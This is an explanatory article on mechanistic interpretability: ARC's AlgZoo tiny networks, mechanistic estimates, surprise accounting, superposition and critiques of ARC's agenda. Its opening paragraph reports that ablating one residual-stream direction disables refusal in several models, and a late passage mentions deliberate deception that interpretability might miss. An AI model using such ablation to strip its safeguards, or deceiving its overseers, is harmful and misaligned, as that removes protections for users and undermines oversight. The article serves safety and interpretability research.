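A proof of this kind can be useful without identifying a unique mechanism. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to establish that removing a single direction from the residual stream makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of such requests. Removing that direction reduced refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Other directions might have the same effect, and the result doesn't explain how the model recognizes a harmful request. But it identifies a change that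 disables the safeguard, which anyone trying to protect the model needs to know.

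## Tiny networks that still resist explanation

With enough experiments, researchers can establish that two attention heads carry an answer, but not that they have found everything that matters in a network. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks meant to test whether a network can be explained completely. The set contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC believes it fully understands a network with 10 parameters and more or less understands one with 32. Despite substantial effort, it failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters, less than eight times as many as the smallest trained adder has.

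### Finding the second-largest number

All three networks read a row of n numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. For the row 3, 1, 4, 2, the answer is the first position. The networks are recurrent and have d hidden ReLU neurons:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(U hₜ + v xₜ)

scores = W hₙ

Here xₜ is the next number, and hₜ lists the neurons' outputs before the network reads it. After the network reads the last number, W turns the neurons' outputs into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. U contains d × d weights, v contains d, and W contains n × d. A network with two neurons that reads two numbers therefore has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 parameters.

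ARC found weights for this smallest case that always give the right answer. At each step, the two neurons do the following:

- new first neuron = ReLU(second neuron − first neuron + x)
- new second neuron = ReLU(first neuron − second neuron − x)

At the end, the score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For the pair 3 and 5, the calculation goes like this:

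| Number read | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ReLU(0 − 0 + 3) = 3 | ReLU(0 − 0 − 3) = 0 |
| 5 | ReLU(0 − 3 + 5) = 2 | ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0 |

The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network picks the 3, which is right because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. When the pair is reversed, the neurons end at 0 and 2, and the network picks the second position. The network needs two neurons because a ReLU cannot output a negative number. The first neuron stores the first number if it is positive, and the second stores its absolute value if it is negative.

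The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are less tidy. When it reads the second number, one neuron subtracts slightly too little of the first number and the other adds slightly too much. Suppose they use 0.8 and 1.2 times the first number, and the numbers are 3 and 3.1. The first neuron outputs 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7 and the second outputs 3.6 − 3.1 = 0.5. The first output is higher, so the answer is still right. If the 1.2 were 1.3, the second neuron would output 0.8 and the network would wrongly pick the 3.1. Training balanced these effects to about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the two numbers are almost equal, on about one pair in 13,000.

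### Deducing the accuracy

Running a network on random examples, the usual way to measure its accuracy, gives a good figure but doesn't explain it. ARC counts something as an explanation only if it leads to a *mechanistic estimate*, an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure. (Strictly, ARC wants to explain the loss that training minimized, but it treats loss and accuracy as interchangeable here.) A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. Without looking at any weights, someone could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore scores the estimates in two ways.

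One score compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, running it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of

p(1 − p) / N

When a network's accuracy is 95.3%, estimating it from 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same computing time as those 1,000 runs should be at least as accurate.

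For the 10-parameter network, deducing the error rate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor never changes the answer, so only the direction of the point (x₀, x₁) from the origin matters. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0, which makes all directions equally likely. The directions that give wrong answers form two thin wedges beside the line where the numbers are equal. Together the wedges cover about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full turn, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000.

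The other score, *surprise accounting*, asks how surprising the network's accuracy still is to someone who has the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs:

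| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true in three cases out of four | 1 | 106 | 107 bits |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, and the last gate is an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation is complete, because either a statement or its opposite is always true. It uses 23 bits because it relies on 23 facts about the gates, each of which could have been true or false. An explanation that lists too many such facts scores badly, even if it is complete.

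Finding the accuracy of the 10-parameter network takes about 40 bits. ARC used 14 bits to check the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in U was larger than 1 in absolute value. The network behaves linearly within each of six regions of inputs, and four of these needed one further check each. In each of the other two regions, ARC checked that two coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹, using 11 bits per region.

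ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. It says only that a total surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets this condition, since training probably had to balance those coefficients. The ten weights take up 320 bits at 32 bits each, which sets only a loose upper limit on the bits of optimization, so the conclusion that even this network is fully understood rests partly on judgment.

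### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking the regions one by one does not scale, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper network, the list of checks would take up far more bits than the weights contain. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let one check cover several regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also helped ARC improve the weights by hand, which raised the accuracy to 99.99%.

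The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job. It found two, numbered 2 and 4, that together keep track of the largest number so far, and two more, 6 and 7, that compare it with the newest number x:

- new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)
- new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)
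- new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

These rules are approximate, since the trained weights are only close to 1, −1 and 0. For a row that starts 3, 1, 4, 2, they give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Largest so far (2 + 4) | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

(If every number so far is negative, the running maximum stays at 0.)

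After the network reads the 2, neuron 7 outputs the largest number minus the newest, 4 − 2 = 2. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest. Without the 4, the largest number is 3, so neuron 6 outputs 3 − 2 = 1. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Neuron 1 combines all four of these neurons to leave out the number two places before the newest.

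ARC extended this idea into a clean design that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums. This hand-built network is 99% accurate, but it has 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network. By the formula above, the 22-neuron network has 726 weights, including zeros.

ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in this design. It can describe five of the 16, and most of the other 11 have many strong connections. Small errors in the approximate rules also add up as the neurons become more complicated. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy and has made finding one a public challenge. Because one estimate could be close by luck, a method has to match sampling on average over many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. ARC says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

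### Readers' attempts and later progress

Two readers posted partial analyses under ARC's announcement. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula that predicts what they pass on to the next step. The formula adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second-largest, and the multiples depend on how long ago the largest arrived. It explained 99.2% of the variation, though closer to 95% in some subsets. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons and could not explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

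The other reader, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any neuron made the network much less accurate, so pruning is unlikely to reveal a smaller circuit inside it. When Keane set all inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the mistakes seem to come from interference by the smaller inputs.

In Keane's account, the network's 16 neurons represent the position jointly rather than having separate functions. As the network reads the input, their combined outputs follow a spiral, and W converts the angle on the spiral into a score for each position. A second pattern, about a quarter as strong, shows whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Both patterns share the same few dimensions of the hidden state.

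ARC replied that Keane seemed close to an explanation and asked for an estimate of the accuracy that deduces the correlations from the weights instead of measuring them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are fixed, every step is linear, so the whole calculation reduces to a single matrix for each pair of positions. When the largest number comes first, three directions explain 94% to 98% of the variation in the scores. But this calculation includes only two numbers per row, and the network makes no mistakes in that case. An estimate of the full network's accuracy also has to account for the other eight numbers.

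ARC's own progress since then has been on networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate the average output of wide, non-recurrent networks more accurately than sampling does, without running the networks. ARC is still working on extending this to trained networks.

The method starts with simple statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that recurrent networks should be much harder, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step. The 432-parameter network is recurrent, trained and narrow, so it has none of the properties that made the wide random networks tractable.

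### Why a narrow network can be harder to read

One possible reason is superposition, in which features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network simple enough to show this directly. It squeezes n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back, and b is a list of constants. Training minimizes

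L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and only two dimensions, the solution depends on how often the features occur together:

| Sparsity | Chance that two or more features are active | What the network learns |
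|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | The two most important features get a dimension each, and the network drops the rest |
| 80% | 26% | The four most important features form two pairs that point in opposite directions |
| 90% | 8% | All five features point to the corners of a pentagon |

Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one axis. If only the first is active, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 on that axis. The network computes 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. But if the second feature is also active, with a value of 0.5, then h is only 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if the two features rarely occur together.

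A pentagon causes interference even when only one feature is active. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. Adding a constant of −0.31 removes these false readings, but it also lowers the correct one to 0.69 unless the network's weights are larger.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial superposition, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from full superposition, where it represents them all.

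Elhage and colleagues suggest that a small network in superposition is noisily simulating a larger, sparser one in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, the larger network would be easier to interpret, as Gao and colleagues' wider sparse models were.

AlgZoo's 432-parameter network might be a 22-neuron design squeezed into 16 neurons. That would explain why most of its neurons have many strong connections and why it makes more mistakes than the hand-built network. Some of the features it needs are sparse, even though its inputs are ten nonzero numbers. For example, only one of the ten leave-one-out maximums differs from the overall maximum.

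This is only a guess, because the trained network may not approximate the hand-built design at all, and Keane's spiral suggests a different method. Training the same kind of network with 22 or more neurons would help test it. If individual neurons then computed the leave-one-out maximums, having too few neurons would be a good explanation for the tangle in the smaller network, but not if the wider network also used a spiral.

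Mixed-up neurons can also have other causes. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for them in InceptionV1, an image network that provided much of the early evidence for it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after some ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which properties of their toy model would carry over to real networks.

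### How strict an explanation needs to be

ARC's standard is stricter than most uses of interpretability require. Someone who wants to predict an unusual error or switch off a behaviour doesn't need to deduce a network's accuracy on all inputs. Gao and colleagues predicted when their model would close brackets wrongly without meeting that standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts at complete reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

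ARC's main reason for the standard is that sampling fails for rare events. Suppose a program flags catastrophic outputs, and developers want to train a model until such outputs almost never occur. If an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

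This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but a weaker reason to define understanding by them. ARC does not expect people to be able to read its explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them to make estimates. A successful estimate for the 432-parameter network might therefore not help people explain how it works. A person could also learn enough about the network to predict many of its mistakes without being able to calculate how often they occur.

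The standard is at least more lenient than mathematical proof. A proof must allow for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have no real effect, so its guarantees weaken as networks grow. ARC's estimates assume there is no further structure until someone finds some, and are then revised. Similarly, most people would estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, although nobody has proved it.

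Even so, some researchers doubt that the approach can work for large models. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of what a network does has no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about the world. It is hard to decide which behaviours to accept without further explanation in this way. If researchers accepted "the model behaves well when asked", they could miss deliberate deception.

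In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source. By this rule, ARC should be able to explain the 432-parameter network completely, because its inputs come from a distribution that ARC chose, all its weights are public, and the task involves no facts about the world. ARC also points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who wants to explain those models completely must be able to explain networks like this one.
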